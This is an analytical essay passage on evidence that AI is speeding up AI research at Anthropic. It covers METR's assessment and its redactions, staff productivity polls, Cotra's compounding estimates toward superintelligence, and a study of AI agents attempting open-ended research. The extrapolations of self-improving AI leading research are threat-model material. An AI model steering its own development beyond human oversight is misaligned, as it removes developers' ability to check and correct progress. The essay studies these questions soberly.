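Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, rather than by working entirely alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

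So people are using the model to help them improve it. This falls short of Good's scenario, in which the machine does the designing. But the feedback he described can still occur with people involved, since a better model can help them build the next one faster.

Anthropic has committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy, which the company meets when its overall progress is twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI use is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already met it, though she had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from it.

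She may be right, but the published figures are too close to the threshold of two to tell. The estimate is 1.9, and its interval extends well above and below two. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest earlier pace, while METR may have compared it with a slow period.

METR raised similar doubts about an earlier judgement by Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the risk report, and KSL quotes its view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

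### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report productivity gains much larger than twofold. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. Suppose a researcher needs 12 hours to prepare an experiment that runs for 60 hours. If Claude cuts the preparation to one hour, she does her own part 12 times as fast, but the result arrives after 61 hours instead of 72. She could start other experiments while she waits, but only with enough computers to run them.

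It is also unclear what people mean by "productive". In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools made them 3 times as fast, at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. People may use AI partly for tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth doing, which would explain the difference. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt even these figures. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff in the company's February risk report, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging such gains accurately.

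*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a productivity gain more strictly. A fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much. People who answer "4x" in a poll have probably never considered this trade.

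Output is harder to exaggerate than a feeling, but it also needs interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate what this increase implies about research. In a simple model of this type, research output is code to the power a multiplied by all other work to the power 1 − a. If a is one third, eight times as much code makes a researcher twice as productive, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

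All of Kwa's models gave a gain of more than two from coding tools alone, but they assume that each line of code is as useful as before. If Claude takes two lines to do what a person did in one, the real increase in code is fourfold and the gain in the simple model falls to 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the acceleration and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that Anthropic had redacted evidence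 for them.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The concern about a roadmap is a good reason if the evidence describes methods a competitor could copy. Withholding commercially sensitive information mostly protects Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence was redacted for each reason.

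Outsiders can check evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A second group of researchers could also study the same data under the same conditions. This would be worth doing because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

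For now, the case rests largely on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's judgement is more convincing because its team changed their minds after seeing the evidence.

Anthropic's interests are a reason for caution. It was preparing to go public at the time, at a valuation Salvaggio puts at $1.4 trillion, and a company whose product speeds up its own development may well attract investors. McCandlish wrote that the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood on its safety threshold.

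### Whether the acceleration will compound

To double its rate of progress, a company must more than double the speed of its researchers, because their work is only part of what progress requires. Cotra estimates the required speedup in three steps.

First, a model's capability depends on both the amount of computing used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Better methods multiply the effect of the computing, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points a year to the index, and computing still does. For the total to double from 10 to 20, methods must now contribute 15 points, three times their earlier contribution. If methods used to contribute two thirds of the total, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

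Second, researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output without more computers then requires nine times as much labour, and her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Third, discoveries get harder, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the new pace, the same amount of labour produces less progress than it did at the start. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10. This is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day, which is different from having a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

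She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the factor of 12 that staff reported. However, the agreement depends heavily on the second step. Research output is proportional to labour to the power a, where a is the weight of labour in research, so speeding up research by a factor of g requires g^(1/a) times as much labour.

| Weight of labour | Methods improve 2 times as fast | Methods improve 3 times as fast |
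|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One half | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 27 |

Nobody has measured this weight well. The results range from 3 to 27, so it isn't very surprising that one of them is close to a number from an informal poll.

Cotra then argues that the gains could compound. If researchers are ten times as fast today, they will build a better model sooner, and it will make them faster still. She gives what she calls a naive extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year. The time could be that short if, for example, the pace doubled with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic has just made two years' worth in a year. At double that pace, the next two years' worth would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and so on, for a total of one more year.

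This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the pace keeps doubling, which in the growth equation means that s is well above zero. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, the next year will bring another two years' worth of progress at the old pace. METR's main figure compares one average rate before October 2025 with one after it, which can't show whether the later rate is still rising. METR does mention some evidence that certain growth rates have increased further in recent months, but not enough to establish a trend.

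Cotra's third step also supports the opposite conclusion. If discoveries keep getting harder, AI has to become more and more useful just to maintain the new pace. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If doubling efficiency always takes twice as much research, doubling the growth rate of efficiency requires research effort to grow by a factor of 2.4² ≈ 5.8 a year. Hiring at the old rate provides a factor of 2.4, so the help from AI must also grow by a factor of 2.4 every year. The gains Anthropic's staff report have grown faster than this, but these reports are the weakest evidence in the assessment.

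METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in methods, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that AI will take over the work people still do as readily as it took over earlier work.

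### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, summer 2026) tested AI agents on the part of research that is hardest to delegate to AI. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results.

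Kirgis and colleagues did not rely on ordinary anonymous reviews because acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. A developer could therefore submit many machine-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional computing for experiments and full web access.

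The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. When one agent got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

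But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and quite close to those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six measurements from inside the model, found that none detected the shift reliably, and concluded that no internal signal would help, though signals it hadn't tested might have. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

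The agents had plenty of time and money left when they gave up their best ideas, and neither spent even half of its language model budget. Both finished papers were also over NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

The agents had received good criticism. They could submit drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it noted that six measurements couldn't rule out all the others. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach.

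If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. The study can't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To test this, someone would have to give the same reviewers a mixture of good and bad papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But the faults they describe seem serious enough to explain the scores without a strong bias. The same faults appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. A more important limitation is that Opus 4.8 is older than the internal models that METR studied, so the experiment may underestimate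 how capable Anthropic's models were by October.

The study doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because its agents worked without the human guidance that Claude gets from Anthropic's staff. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, which is also a case of AI assisting people. If people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, agents that are good at engineering can save them a great deal of time. Lenat had a similar role when he read Eurisko's results and removed the bad rules.

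How far the acceleration can go depends on how often building AI requires that kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work is open-ended research and how much is repeatedly improving a known score. They list several tasks of the second kind where agents have already beaten human experts, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model. If most progress comes from such tasks, agents could do nearly all of the work without being able to write an acceptable conference paper. If progress also depends on occasional new ideas about what to improve, people will remain the slow part of the process until agents get better at coming up with those ideas.

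### Progress where answers can be checked

Salvaggio thinks METR's assessment measures only one kind of progress. The problems in its tests typically have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Companies also train their models on such problems, using automatic checks as feedback. Salvaggio argues that models trained this way will improve at checkable tasks, but that this doesn't show they are improving at the other skills they would need in order to improve themselves.

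METR agrees with part of this. It limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and says the index's focus on easily verified tasks may have led it to overestimate the acceleration. Salvaggio adds that METR doesn't report which tests went into the estimate, so outsiders can't judge how narrow they are.

His argument is weaker as an objection to an intelligence explosion. Much of AI research is checkable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at the narrow abilities that help build better AI, the feedback could strengthen even while their other abilities lag.

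The objection is much stronger against the claim that machines are coming to model the world better than people. A researcher who finds a better training method has learned how a change in a network's design affects its behaviour. This is a causal model, but only of one small part of the world, and that part is unusually easy to experiment on. The researcher can build the network, change one thing, run it again and measure the result within days, and a failed experiment wastes little except computing time.

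Another limitation of the tests behind the index is that, if their writers already know the answers, a high score shows only that a model has caught up with what they know. The model could still be ahead of any one of them, because no one knows the answers in every subject. But to show that it models some part of the world better than the relevant science does, it would have to get something right that the science got wrong or hadn't yet found out. The Riemann proof did this in mathematics, and the learned weather models did it for tomorrow's weather. A faster rise in test scores is only indirect evidence that more such results will follow in other subjects.

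Salvaggio quotes a November prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away". Patel thinks this will lead to AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Better AI researchers could help with other fields, for example by designing systems that learn from fewer examples. But an engineer may have to wait years to learn how a new barrage will change the seabed, and a faster way of training networks wouldn't shorten the wait.
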